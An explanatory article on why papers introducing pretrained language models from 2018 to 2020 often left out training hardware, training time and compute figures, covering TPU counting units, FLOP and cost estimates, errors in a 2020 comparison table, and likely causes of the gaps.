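# Missing training hardware, training time and compute figures in papers on pretrained language models

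## What are training hardware, training time and compute?

A pretrained language model is a computer program that has learned the patterns of a language from a large body of text and that people then adapt to tasks such as answering questions or sorting reviews. Training takes specialised chips, often dozens or hundreds, running for days or weeks. The papers that introduced such models between 2018 and 2020 described each model's design and training text, but many did not report some or all of the chips used, the training time and the amount of calculation.

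In *On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models*, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020) tried to list the hardware, training time and compute used to train the best-known models released between January 2018 and September 2019, including OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 and Google's BERT. They had to leave several cells of their table empty, and wrote of an "unfortunate lack of details". They wanted the figures mainly so that readers could compare models fairly, but they also thought that heavy use of computing resources might harm the environment and make models harder to move to smaller devices.

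### Pretraining, fine-tuning and parameters

Pretraining is the training of a model on a large body of unlabelled text before anyone adapts it to a particular task. The text needs no labels because it already contains the right answers. GPT learns by predicting the next word from the words before it, and BERT learns by filling in hidden words. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a much smaller dataset for one task. BERT's pretraining text came to 13 GB, while the datasets in GLUE, a standard collection of nine language-understanding tests, have between 634 and about 393,000 training examples each.

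Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Among the models that Aßenmacher and Heumann compared, this ranged from 33 million for ULMFiT, an early 2018 model, to 1.5 billion for the largest version of GPT-2. The number of parameters alone does not determine how much computation training took, because developers can train a small model on a lot of text or a large model on little.

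### GPUs, TPUs and three ways to count them

"Training hardware" means the type of chip used in a training run, including its generation, and the number of chips. Most of the calculations in training can run at the same time, so chips that do many calculations in parallel are far more effective than ordinary processors, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains. The two kinds that matter here are the GPU (graphics processing unit), mostly made by Nvidia, and the TPU (tensor processing unit), which Google designs for AI and has rented to outside customers since February 2018.

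Counting GPUs is mostly straightforward, because one GPU is normally one chip. TPUs are harder to count because Google rented out the second and third generations (v2 and v3), which it was using when BERT and its successors appeared, as "Cloud TPU" devices, each a single board with four chips. Google's launch announcement, reprinted by insideHPC (2018), gave the speed of the whole board as 180 teraflops, or 180 trillion operations per second. Each chip has two cores, the parts that do the arithmetic. The Register's *Meet TPU 3.0* (2018) gave the same layout for v3. Chao and Saeta (2019), in *Cloud TPU*, a set of Google conference slides, listed 22.5 teraflops for each v2 core, which adds up to 180 across the board's eight cores.

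An author who writes "128 TPUs" might mean 128 devices (512 chips), 128 chips, or 128 cores (64 chips). The largest reading is eight times the smallest. Some papers specify the unit. *RealFormer* (He, Ravula and colleagues, 2020), a Google paper that retrained several sizes of BERT, reports using 128 v3 cores and adds in brackets that this is 64 chips. Google's product names count cores, so a single v3 device, which has eight, is called "v3-8" in Google Cloud's documentation, *TPU v3*.

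The TPU generation matters as well as the count. Chao and Saeta put a v3 board at 420 teraflops, 2.3 times the speed of a v2 board, so "16 Cloud TPUs" with no version number leaves the speed of the hardware uncertain by that factor. Published speeds for v3 also differ. Chao and Saeta's figure works out to 105 teraflops for each of the board's four chips, while Google Cloud now lists 123. The meaning of "device" has changed too. In 2018 a device was four chips, but on Ironwood, a recent TPU generation, programmers see each chip as two devices, according to Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*.

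### Elapsed time, chip-hours and FLOP

Training time is the elapsed time of a run. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the example of ten GPUs that train a model for one hour, where the training time is one hour, not ten. Training time is therefore a poor guide to how much work the chips did. Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, are a better one. Pretraining the standard version of BERT-Large took He and colleagues 58 hours on 64 chips, and pretraining the bigger BERT-xLarge took them 136 hours on 128 chips. The bigger model took 2.3 times as long but used 4.7 times as many chip-hours (17,408 against 3,712).

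Chip-hours on different chips are not comparable, since a v3 chip does more arithmetic in an hour than a v2 chip. Researchers therefore count the arithmetic operations instead. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines a FLOP as one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that all the chips perform in training a model.

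The spelling can mislead readers because writers use both "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either the rate or the total. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an influential post on the growth of training runs, uses "TFLOPS" for the speed of a chip in one calculation and "GFLOPS" for the amount of work per image in another. Papers also differ in how they count a multiply-add, which is a multiplication followed by an addition. Some count it as one operation, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the group fills in its database, counts it as two FLOP, as OpenAI did.

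OpenAI's post also popularised a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the total from performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for one day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this equals 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 10<sup>20</sup>. Although its name includes a rate, the unit is an amount of computation, just as a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy. OpenAI meant it to count the operations that the chips actually performed, not the number they could have performed at top speed.

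### How one figure leads to the next

Suppose a team trains a model on 100 identical chips for 10 days. The table describes this run, from its hardware to its electricity bill. Each figure in the lower rows requires information beyond the number of chips and the training time.

| Quantity | In the example | What one needs to know to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 100 chips × 240 hours = 24,000 | The number of chips and the elapsed time |
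| Training compute | 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or 40 petaflop/s-days | Also the peak speed of the chip (here 100 teraFLOP/s) and the utilization (here 40%) |
| Rental cost | $48,000 | Chip-hours and the price (here $2 per chip-hour) |
| Energy, chips only | 7,200 kilowatt-hours | Chip-hours and the power draw (here 300 watts per chip) |
| Energy, whole facility | About 14,200 kilowatt-hours | Also the overhead of the servers and the building |

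Peak speed is the easiest of these to look up if the paper names the exact chip. It depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips run faster on shorter formats, so manufacturers list several peak speeds for one chip, and careful developers report which format they used.

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that a run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50 percent. In the example, the same chips running for ten days would deliver 30 petaflop/s-days at 30 percent utilization and 50 at 50 percent. Outsiders rarely know the true value. Of the 3,731 models in the Epoch AI database, 64 percent have an entry for parameters, 23 percent for the number of chips and 15 percent for training time. Only 63 models, or 2 percent, have an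 entry for utilization in the stricter sense, which excludes calculations that did not affect the final model.

Training cost is calculated from chip-hours, not directly from FLOP. The $2 in the example is close to Epoch AI's general price for an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The unit of the price matters as much as the unit of the hardware. When Google opened its TPUs to customers, it charged $6.50 per Cloud TPU per hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Deploys TPU To Google Cloud Service*. A Cloud TPU was a board of four chips, so sixteen boards cost about $2,500 for a day. Someone who took the price to be per chip would calculate almost $10,000.

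Rental price is also only one way to measure cost. A company that owns its chips pays to buy them and then spreads that expense over everything it runs on them. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the largest training runs used hardware worth several million dollars, and noted that each run's share of that expense was much lower.

Calculating energy requires the chip's power draw, which also varies during use. Google Cloud lists 123 to 262 watts for a v3 chip, with a mean of 220. To include the rest of the server, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.82, a factor based on one Nvidia machine. It then multiplies by 1.08, its factor for 2025, to include cooling and other uses in the building. Together these factors nearly double the figure in the example.

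If a paper gives only the total FLOP, a reader can work backwards through the table, dividing by the chip's speed and an assumed utilization to get chip-hours, and then estimate money or energy. But the reader has to know or guess which chip was used. If the team in the example had used chips twice as fast at the same hourly price and utilization, the FLOP total would be unchanged but the bill would be $24,000. A FLOP total is therefore good for comparing the amount of computation behind two models, but on its own it is a weak basis for estimating what either of them cost.

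### The final run and the work around it

All of the figures above could refer to one training run or to a whole project. The final training run is the one that produced the released model. Development compute is all other compute used in the project: small trials, runs to choose settings such as the learning rate (how strongly each step of training changes the parameters), and failed runs. Suppose the team in the example first ran 30 one-day trials on 10 chips each, then lost an attempt after six days on all 100 chips. These runs add 900 chip-days to the final run's 1,000 and raise the cost from $48,000 to $91,200.

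By convention, training compute covers only the final version of a model, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, also recommends the FLOP of the final run as the main figure to publish. The article says that including the earlier experiments would be more rigorous but harder. Aßenmacher and Heumann put more weight on the experiments, partly because they use energy and partly because they show other people how difficult a model is to train. They found no article that reported the time spent on these experiments.

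It is also not always clear whether total compute includes fine-tuning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which discusses regulators' use of compute figures to identify models of potential concern, recommends looking at the large pretraining run. Epoch AI counts both pretraining and fine-tuning. For a model fine-tuned from an already published one, Epoch's total compute figure includes the older model's training, but its training time figure does not, so dividing compute by time would give a meaningless speed.

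### Who uses the figures

Researchers who compare methods want to know training compute because a new model may score better through better design or just more calculation, and they cannot tell which from benchmark scores alone. People who plan to repeat or adapt a run want to know what it will take, so the type and number of chips and the elapsed time are often more useful to them than a FLOP total. People who have to fit a model onto a phone or a single GPU care instead about inference, which means running the finished model to get an output. Generating one token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word, takes roughly two FLOP for every parameter in use, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*. A model that uses a billion parameters at a time thus needs about two billion FLOP per token, however long its training took.

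## What did language-model papers from 2018 to 2020 report?

Most of the papers gave some information about the computers used to train their models, but each left out something different. Seven of the nine models compared here also appear in Aßenmacher and Heumann's table of computing resources. They excluded ELMo from the table, and ELECTRA came out after their paper.

Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder introduced ULMFiT in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018). A month later Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, introduced ELMo. Both models process text one token at a time. The other seven are transformers, which take in a whole passage at once. OpenAI released GPT in June 2018 and GPT-2 in February 2019. Between those dates Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, presented Google's model, and four teams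 then set out to improve on it:

- Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, trained a model to predict the words of a passage in random order.
- Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's design and trained it for longer on more text.
- Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, reduced the number of parameters by using the same ones in every layer.
- Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, trained a model to spot words that a smaller model had swapped in.

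In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum collected some of the same hardware and training-time figures to estimate the cost of training. Some figures reached later readers only through this paper.

The table shows the figures for each model and where they appeared. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Hardware | Training time | Total compute | Where the figures appeared |
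|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT | – | – | – | No figures in the paper |
| ELMo | 3 GTX 1080 GPUs | 14 days | – | Clark and colleagues; also Strubell and colleagues, who credit the ELMo paper |
| GPT | 8 P6000 GPUs | 25 or 30 days | 0.96 petaflop/s-days | OpenAI blog post (30 days, compute); Clark and colleagues (25 days, P6000) |
| BERT-Base | 16 TPU chips, v2 or v3 | 4 days | – | Paper |
| BERT-Large | 64 TPU chips, v2 or v3 | 4 days | – | Paper |
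| GPT-2, largest version | 32 or 128 TPU v3 chips | 7 days | – | Reddit, through Strubell and colleagues (32 chips, 7 days); press (128 chips) |
| XLNet-Large | 512 TPU v3 chips | 5.5 days | – | Paper |
| RoBERTa | 1,024 V100 GPUs | About 1 day for a shorter run; – for the final run | – | Paper |
| ALBERT, largest version | 64 to 512 TPU v3, unit unclear | 32 hours for a shorter run; – for the final runs | – | Paper |
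| ELECTRA-Base | 16 TPU v3, unit unclear | 4 days | 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | Paper |
| ELECTRA-Large | – | – | 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | Paper |

### What each paper left out

Of the papers on BERT and its four successors, only the XLNet paper gives the exact chip, the number of chips and the training time for its main model. It reports training on 512 TPU v3 chips for about 5.5 days. The word "chips" makes clear that 512 is the number of devices rather than cores.

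Devlin and colleagues reported BERT's training figures in an appendix. BERT-Base trained for four days on 4 Cloud TPUs (16 chips), and BERT-Large for four days on 16 Cloud TPUs (64 chips). They did not say whether the chips were v2 or the much faster v3. Later, Aßenmacher and Heumann gave two compute estimates for each size of BERT, one for each chip generation, while Strubell and colleagues listed the hardware as v2 without giving a reason.

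The RoBERTa and ALBERT papers leave out figures for the final run. Each training step processes a batch of passages and then updates the model's parameters once. Liu and colleagues reported that training RoBERTa for 100,000 steps on 16 GB of text took approximately one day on 1,024 V100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPU of the time. They gave no time for the final model, which they trained for 500,000 steps on 160 GB of text and compared with other models. If the same GPUs ran at the same speed, that run took about five days.

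Lan and colleagues wrote that they trained ALBERT on Cloud TPU v3, using 64 to 512 TPUs "depending on model size". They did not say how many each model used, and "TPU" here could mean a device or a chip. They reported that the largest ALBERT took 32 hours to train for 125,000 steps, to compare it with a BERT-Large trained for about as long (34 hours). Their best ALBERT models trained for 1 million and 1.5 million steps, which would take about 11 and 16 days at the same speed, but the paper does not give a training time for either.

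ELECTRA gives the hardware, training time and compute for its smaller models. ELECTRA-Small, for example, took four days on a single V100. For ELECTRA-Large, the paper gives the compute (3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or about 36 petaflop/s-days), the number of steps and the batch size, but not the hardware or training time. Clark and colleagues preferred FLOP partly because the count does not depend on how well the code is optimised. They also told readers to take their training times "with a grain of salt", since the models had run on different hardware. But they conceded that a FLOP count can miss real gains in speed. ALBERT, for instance, trains faster partly because its chips have fewer parameters to send to each other.

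The papers described the training procedure in much more detail than the hardware. Devlin and colleagues gave the number of steps (1 million) and the batch size (256 passages), and noted that they used shorter passages for the first 90 percent of the steps to save time. Yang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Lan and colleagues, and Clark and colleagues also gave steps and batch sizes. Peters and colleagues wrote that they pretrained ELMo on a corpus of about 30 million sentences, going through it ten times, but gave no chips or training time in that passage. An outsider can count the operations used in training from the model's design and details like these, without knowing the hardware, and Clark and colleagues did so for several older models.

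### The four situations

Aßenmacher and Heumann sorted the papers by how much their authors had reported about compute. They distinguished four situations:

- no information at all, as with GPT-2;
- the hardware only, as with RoBERTa and ALBERT;
- the hardware and the training time, as with BERT and XLNet;
- a calculated standard measure, as with GPT, for which OpenAI published a total in petaflop/s-days.

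They called the lack of any information "clearly unsatisfactory". They wrote that papers giving the hardware, with or without the training time, "basically provide (almost) all of the necessary information" and only fail to convert it to a standard measure.

This is fair to papers that gave both hardware and time, but too generous to papers that gave only hardware. Aßenmacher and Heumann estimated compute with a formula from OpenAI:

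petaflop/s-days = number of devices × petaflop/s per device × days × utilization

The compute estimates use an assumed utilization of one third throughout. The formula also requires the number of training days, and the compute cells for RoBERTa and ALBERT are empty in the table.

The original papers also don't fit the four groups as neatly as the list suggests. ULMFiT belongs with GPT-2, since Aßenmacher and Heumann wrote elsewhere in their paper that Howard and Ruder gave no information on computing resources. RoBERTa and ALBERT fall between two groups, because each paper gives the training time for a shorter run. The BERT paper doesn't give the TPU generation. OpenAI published GPT's total compute in a blog post, as Aßenmacher and Heumann noted in a footnote, so none of the seven papers in their table contains a standard measure of compute, though the ELECTRA paper, which is not in the table,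 does.

A paper that reports a standard measure does not always give the reader more information than one that reports hardware and training time, although Aßenmacher and Heumann saw the standard measure as the goal because it would make papers comparable. A reader can use the formula to estimate XLNet's approximate total from its 512 v3 chips and 5.5 days, but cannot work out the number of chips or days from ELECTRA-Large's FLOP total, which is given without naming a chip. GPT's 0.96 petaflop/s-days comes from the same formula with the same assumed utilization, so it is no more precise than a reader's own estimate from the hardware and time.

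### Errors in the 2020 table

Four entries in Aßenmacher and Heumann's table differ from what the developers published or from other sources. These differences don't change the general finding that details were missing, but they matter to anyone copying figures from the table.

The table's entry for RoBERTa lists the hardware as "DGX-1 GPUs (8x32GB V100)" and the training time as not available. A DGX-1 is an Nvidia server with eight GPUs, so a reader could easily think that RoBERTa trained on eight GPUs. It trained on 1,024, or 128 such servers. Liu and colleagues mentioned the DGX-1 where they described their set-up, but gave the number of GPUs and a training time two sections later. Marking the time as not available is partly correct, because the entry also lists 160 GB of training text and so describes the final model, for which they gave no time. But the table doesn't show that they gave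 a time for another run.

For GPT the table lists eight "P600" GPUs, about 30 days and 0.96 petaflop/s-days. Putting these figures into the formula shows what speed the calculation assumed:

0.96 = 8 × speed × 30 × 1/3, so speed = 0.012 petaflop/s, or 12 teraflop/s per GPU

The speed used in the calculation is that of a P6000, Nvidia's large workstation card of the time. The P600 was a small card roughly a tenth as fast. Clark and colleagues also list GPT's hardware as eight P6000s. "P600" is therefore almost certainly a typing error, whether Aßenmacher and Heumann made it or copied it from the blog post. The error does not affect their compute figure, which is based on the P6000's speed, but anyone who repeated the calculation with the P600's speed would get a total about ten times too low.

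The XLNet entry is probably out of date. The table gives about 2.5 days on 512 chips, but the revised XLNet paper gives about 5.5 days on the same number. In July 2019 Liu and colleagues recorded XLNet's batch size as about 2,000 passages, but the revised paper gives 8,192. There, Yang and colleagues explain that they reused RoBERTa's settings to make the comparison between the two models fairer. So they seem to have trained XLNet again with batches about four times as large, and the 2.5 days probably belong to the first run. Aßenmacher and Heumann had little time to notice the change, because the revised paper includes test results from 14 December 2019 and they dated their own paper 6 January 2020. With 5.5 days, their formula would give 98.6 petaflop/s-days instead of 44.8.

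The table lists 64 to 1,024 TPUs for ALBERT, but the current version of Lan and colleagues' paper gives 64 to 512. The higher number may come from an earlier version. As the XLNet entry also shows, authors revise papers after publishing them online, so a hardware figure is useful only if the reader knows which version, and therefore which run, it describes.

### Figures from Reddit, the press and private questions

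Other researchers sometimes found figures that a paper had left out, as happened with GPT-2. According to Aßenmacher and Heumann, OpenAI's paper has no information about computing resources. Strubell and colleagues listed 32 TPU v3 chips and one week for the largest version, and explained in a footnote that the information came "via the authors on Reddit". Aßenmacher and Heumann took these figures from Strubell and colleagues, converted the 32 chips into 8 Cloud TPUs and calculated 7.84 petaflop/s-days. A reader of their table has to go back to Strubell and colleagues' footnote to learn that the figures came from a forum comment. The comment covered only one of GPT-2's four sizes, and the table's hardware, time and compute cells for the medium size are empty.

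Synced, a technology news site, cited The Register for the claim that OpenAI had used 256 TPU v3 cores. That is 128 chips, four times the 32 in the other account. The difference may come from different ways of counting TPUs. A device has eight cores, so 256 cores make up 32 devices, and quite possibly someone mistook 32 devices for 32 chips. If so, the training compute was about 31 petaflop/s-days rather than 7.84. This is a guess, since the paper has no figure that could settle the question.

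The origin of ELMo's figures is also unclear. Strubell and colleagues and Clark and colleagues both report that it was trained on three GTX 1080 GPUs for two weeks. Strubell and colleagues credit the ELMo paper. Clark and colleagues give no source, but they thank Matthew Peters, the paper's first author, for answering questions about ELMo.

In their acknowledgements, Clark and colleagues thank Peters and other researchers who worked on six earlier models for answering questions: ELMo, GPT, XLNet, RoBERTa, ALBERT and SpanBERT, another variant of BERT. They do not say what the questions were, and some may not have been about hardware. But they thank Alec Radford, GPT's first author, for answers about that model, and their figure for GPT is 25 days, while Aßenmacher and Heumann's table gives 30. Radford probably gave them a more exact number than the round month. Lan and colleagues also thank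 two of RoBERTa's authors for clarifying its experimental setup, and Zihang Dai, whom Clark and colleagues thank too, for clarifying XLNet.

Asking authors for missing figures is sensible and evidently worked in these cases, but it has two drawbacks. Each new team has to ask again, as happened with XLNet and RoBERTa, unless the previous team publishes the answers. And Clark and colleagues did not mark which entries in their table came from a paper and which from a private answer, so readers cannot tell how to check them. Personal contacts probably helped too. Quoc Le, for example, co-wrote both the XLNet and ELECTRA papers. A student without such contacts might have found it harder to get a reply, though there is no evidence in these papers of whether that happened.

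### Which items should a paper report?

Aßenmacher and Heumann blamed the gaps on the lack of a clear reporting standard and proposed a starting point for one. They listed eleven items and graded each by how much effort it takes to report, how many articles already reported it and how much it matters for reproducing the work.

| Item | Feasibility | Current practice | Relevance for reproducing the work |
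|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | Easy | Every article | Crucial |
| Number of parameters | Easy | Most articles | Crucial |
| Tuning method | Easy | Some articles | High |
| Tuning time | Easy | No article | Medium |
| Time spent on experiments | Difficult | No article | Low |
| Computational resources | Easy | Most articles | High |
| Training time | Easy | Most articles | Medium |
| Information on the training text | Easy | Every article | Crucial |
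| Availability of the training text | Difficult | Some articles | Crucial |
| Test scores of a single model without tuning | Difficult | No article | Low |
| Test scores of a single tuned model | Easy | Every article | Crucial |

They were satisfied with current practice for only three of the items: the architecture, the number of parameters and the information on the training text. They also warned that the grades were more or less subjective and were based on a handful of influential papers.

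The grades support the view that the omission was partial. Aßenmacher and Heumann found that most articles reported computational resources and most reported training time. Their own table supports the first finding, since the developers of five of the seven models gave at least the type of chip. The second finding holds only if shorter runs are counted. The table has a time from the developers' own publications for three models, GPT, BERT and XLNet, and the shorter runs that Liu and colleagues and Lan and colleagues described bring the number to five. XLNet is the only model whose paper itself gives the type of chip, the number of chips and the time of the final run.

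Nobody reported tuning time, the time spent on runs to choose settings, although Aßenmacher and Heumann thought it easy to report. Some authors described how they tuned. Clark and colleagues listed the four learning rates they tried for their Small and Base models and the five values they tried for another setting. Liu and colleagues wrote that they tuned the learning rate separately for each experiment and that training was very sensitive to one setting of the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters. These details show that tuning matters, but not whether someone training a similar model should plan for a few extra runs or a hundred.

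Aßenmacher and Heumann give time spent on experiments low relevance in the table, though they emphasize it elsewhere. The table covers only what is needed to reproduce a model, and someone repeating the successful run does not need to know how many runs failed before it.

They graded this item as difficult because a team has to know about the requirement in advance to track all its experiments. Strubell and colleagues showed that a team with good logs can also count its experiments afterwards. They went through the records of one of their own projects, a model that analyses the grammar of sentences, and found 4,789 training jobs over 172 days. The shortest crashed after three minutes and the longest ran for nine days.

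## Why were the figures left out?

Few authors explain why they leave information out of a paper. Clark and colleagues explained why they preferred FLOP to hours, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states why OpenAI withheld that model's hardware and compute. Most other explanations are guesses by researchers who later looked for the figures.

### No reporting standard

Aßenmacher and Heumann wrote that the gaps were "not a carelessness of the authors" and put them down to the lack of a clear reporting standard. They do not mention asking the authors, so this is a charitable reading of the papers rather than a finding. It does fit the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT papers, which all reported some of these details, though not the same ones, whereas teams who wanted to hide their figures would probably have reported none.

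When the teams that released ULMFiT, ELMo and GPT in 2018 left out these figures, they were doing what most of their colleagues did. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, checked 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025 for information about their environmental impact. For 17 percent of the models from 2010 to 2018, the developers had published either compute data or the model itself, which lets outsiders estimate the impact. None had published a figure for energy or emissions. Luccioni and colleagues found this unsurprising, since models then needed much less computation and few people reported resource use.

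According to *Please Report Your Compute*, another obstacle is that few standard tools exist for measuring compute, and those that do are often unreliable. Its authors tried profilers, programs that count operations while a model runs, and found that they sometimes counted too many or too few.

This obstacle applies only to FLOP totals, since recording how many chips ran for how many days does not require a profiler. Even FLOP totals could be estimated despite it. Clark and colleagues used the counter built into TensorFlow, Google's software for building models, checked the results by hand and listed their assumptions in an appendix. They assumed, for example, that the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes as many operations as the forward pass, which produces the output. They acknowledged that this is not exactly right, but it holds for the matrix multiplications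 that make up most of the computation.

There is some evidence that companies disclose more figures when asked to fill in a standard form. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers an index that scores AI companies on how much they disclose. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to report on a fixed list of items, and several disclosed the FLOP and hardware behind their main models for the first time. The companies also had a public score at stake, so the form may not be the only reason they did so.

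### Cloud computing

Aßenmacher and Heumann also suggested a cause for the missing guidelines. They wrote that the lack "may be partly attributed" to the fast-growing hardware options of cloud computing, in which customers rent machines from a provider over the internet. They made this suggestion in half a sentence, without giving evidence or explaining how more hardware options would lead to a lack of guidelines.

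Cloud rental could explain some of the missing hardware details. A customer rents a machine by its product name without seeing it, and the provider decides which parts it contains. The name need not reveal the number of chips or their generation, so when the customer repeats it in a paper, readers have to know what the provider meant by it at the time.

Even people who knew hardware well confused these names. Tim Dettmers, who wrote a blog post on hardware for deep learning, tried to explain "confusions" about how BERT's TPUs compared with GPUs. He described BERT-Base's hardware as "4 TPU pods (16 TPU chips)" and BERT-Large's as 16 TPUs (64 chips), calling the same four-chip board both a pod and a TPU in one sentence. Google used "pod" for a much larger cluster of boards.

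Strubell and colleagues' upper estimate for the cloud cost of training BERT-Base on TPUs may be four times too high. They calculated $6,912 from 16 chips × 96 hours × $4.50, the higher of their hourly prices for second-generation TPUs. Google's launch price was for a board of four chips. If the $4.50 was also per board, the upper estimate should have been $1,728.

Cloud offerings also change quickly. Google announced its third generation of TPUs within a year of renting out the second. Sochat and Milroy (2025), in *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models*, write that hardware innovation has since centralised on the cloud and that demand for AI now shapes it. A guideline that listed approved machines by name would have needed constant revision, so Aßenmacher and Heumann's suggestion is reasonable but limited.

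Energy use was the hardest figure to obtain for models trained on rented hardware. For models trained on GPUs, Strubell and colleagues ran the training code themselves for up to a day and measured the power draw with Nvidia's monitoring software. For models trained on TPUs, they gave the training hours and price but left power and carbon blank, citing a "lack of public information on power draw for this hardware". Google has since published power figures for third-generation TPUs.

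Renting hardware does not stop researchers from knowing these figures. They pay by the hour, so they know what type of machine they rented, how many and for how long. OpenAI, for example, was an outside customer for Google's TPUs, and GPT-2's authors could still give the number of chips and the training time on Reddit.

Researchers could also estimate carbon emissions for rented machines. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) introduced an online calculator and listed the main factors that affect emissions: the server's location and electricity grid, the length of training, and the make and model of the hardware. For models trained on commercial clouds, *Counting Carbon* (Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia, 2023) used emission factors published by the cloud companies.

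Some of the gaps concern hardware that doesn't look rented at all, such as RoBERTa's Nvidia servers and GPT's workstation cards.

Cloud computing therefore explains vague or incomparable descriptions, such as ALBERT's "TPUs", better than it explains missing figures. Even the vagueness was avoidable, since Devlin and colleagues worked for the company that designed BERT's chips and could have named the generation by adding "v2" or "v3".

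### Training times that mislead

A careful researcher might leave out training time because it invites bad comparisons. This was what worried Clark and colleagues, some of whose times also came from unoptimised code. Two rows of their table show the problem:

| Model | Hardware | Time | TPU- or GPU-days | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 8 P6000 GPUs | 25 days | 200 | 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP |
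| BERT-Base, retrained by Clark and colleagues | 16 TPU v3 | 4 days | 64 | 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP |

Training BERT-Base took 1.6 times as many operations as training GPT. It finished in a sixth of the time, and used a third of the total chip time, because it ran on more and faster chips. Both time measures therefore make BERT-Base look less compute-intensive than GPT.

Strubell and colleagues shared this worry and asked for a measure of training that doesn't depend on the hardware, such as the number of operations needed before a model stops improving. *Please Report Your Compute* goes further and calls training time and hardware alone "not an acceptable substitute" for a FLOP total.

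Distrust of training hours explains very few of the gaps, though. Clark and colleagues gave the times and hardware for every model in that table and put the warning beside them. They gave only FLOP for ELECTRA-Large. Distrust of hours may be why, but they do not say so. Someone who left out hours for this reason would presumably have given a FLOP total instead, and the papers on ULMFiT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT do not contain one.

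Strubell and colleagues also wanted authors to report training time and computing resources alongside any hardware-independent measure, to help people who plan to retrain the model.

### Leaderboards and unanswered emails

Researchers had little to gain from reporting compute. The best-known measure of success was the GLUE leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score. In *Which \*BERT?*, a survey of BERT and its relatives, Xia, Wu and Van Durme (2020) describe a race in which GPT overtook ELMo days after ELMo won a best-paper award, and wonder what each new paper contributed besides a higher score. Aßenmacher and Heumann list leaderboard scores of 88.4 for XLNet, 88.5 for RoBERTa and 89.4 for ALBERT, which all came out between June and September 2019.

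Leaderboard scores did not show how much compute had gone into them. For their leaderboard entry, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of ELECTRA for each task and combined the best ten, even though their paper was about efficiency. They complained that such tricks take a lot of compute and make scientific comparisons less clear, and they also published results without most of the tricks. Other researchers were under the same pressure to score well.

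Papers could also win prizes without clearly disclosing their compute. *Please Report Your Compute* reports that none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three large AI conferences in 2021 stated their compute unambiguously.

Xia and colleagues thought pretraining papers could easily report model sizes and runtimes, so they did not see effort as the barrier. They proposed separate leaderboards for different limits on computing resources, which would let researchers with less hardware compete and give people a reason to measure the resources they use.

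Authors also seem to have reported compute when it helped their case. ELECTRA's selling point was that it needed less compute, and its paper is the only one of the nine with a FLOP total. Lan and colleagues gave a training time for ALBERT in a comparison meant to show that it beat BERT-Large in about the same time. This is an inference from a few papers, and XLNet is evidence against it, because Yang and colleagues gave the exact chips and number of days used to train it without claiming that it needed little compute. Incentives probably explain better why reviewers and readers did not insist on the figures than why a particular team left them out.

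Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia sampled 500 papers published between 2012 and 2021 and emailed the first author of each to ask where the model had been trained, on what hardware and for how long in total. After several reminders, they had usable information for 95 models from 77 papers, a response rate of 15.4 percent.

The survey reports that only 15 percent of authors "were willing to share" the information, but gives no reasons for the other 85 percent. Some may have refused. Others may have changed jobs and email addresses, lost their logs or had no time to look, especially if their paper was nine years old. The sample also covered image recognition and translation, so many of the papers were not about pretrained language models. The survey shows that most figures stay missing even when someone asks for them, but it doesn't establish the cause.

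Clark et al. seem to have had more success getting answers from the developers of six earlier language models, but those developers were close colleagues and the work was recent.

### Deliberate secrecy

Secrecy is a poor explanation for the figures missing from papers published from 2018 to 2020. OpenAI published GPT's total compute in a blog post, and GPT-2's developers answered questions about its hardware on a public forum. Some researchers may have withheld figures for commercial reasons, but this is speculation.

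In the 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for giving no further details about the model's size, hardware, training compute, training text or training method. It said it would share technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

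The same report has a chart that shows how GPT-4's error in predicting text compares with that of smaller models. OpenAI fitted a curve to the smaller models:

L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c

Here L is the error, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants that OpenAI chose to fit the data. The curve, fitted to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, accurately predicted GPT-4's error. But the chart gives compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so it shows how fast the error fell as compute grew, but not how much compute any of the models used. OpenAI clearly knew how much compute GPT-4 used and deliberately left the figure out.

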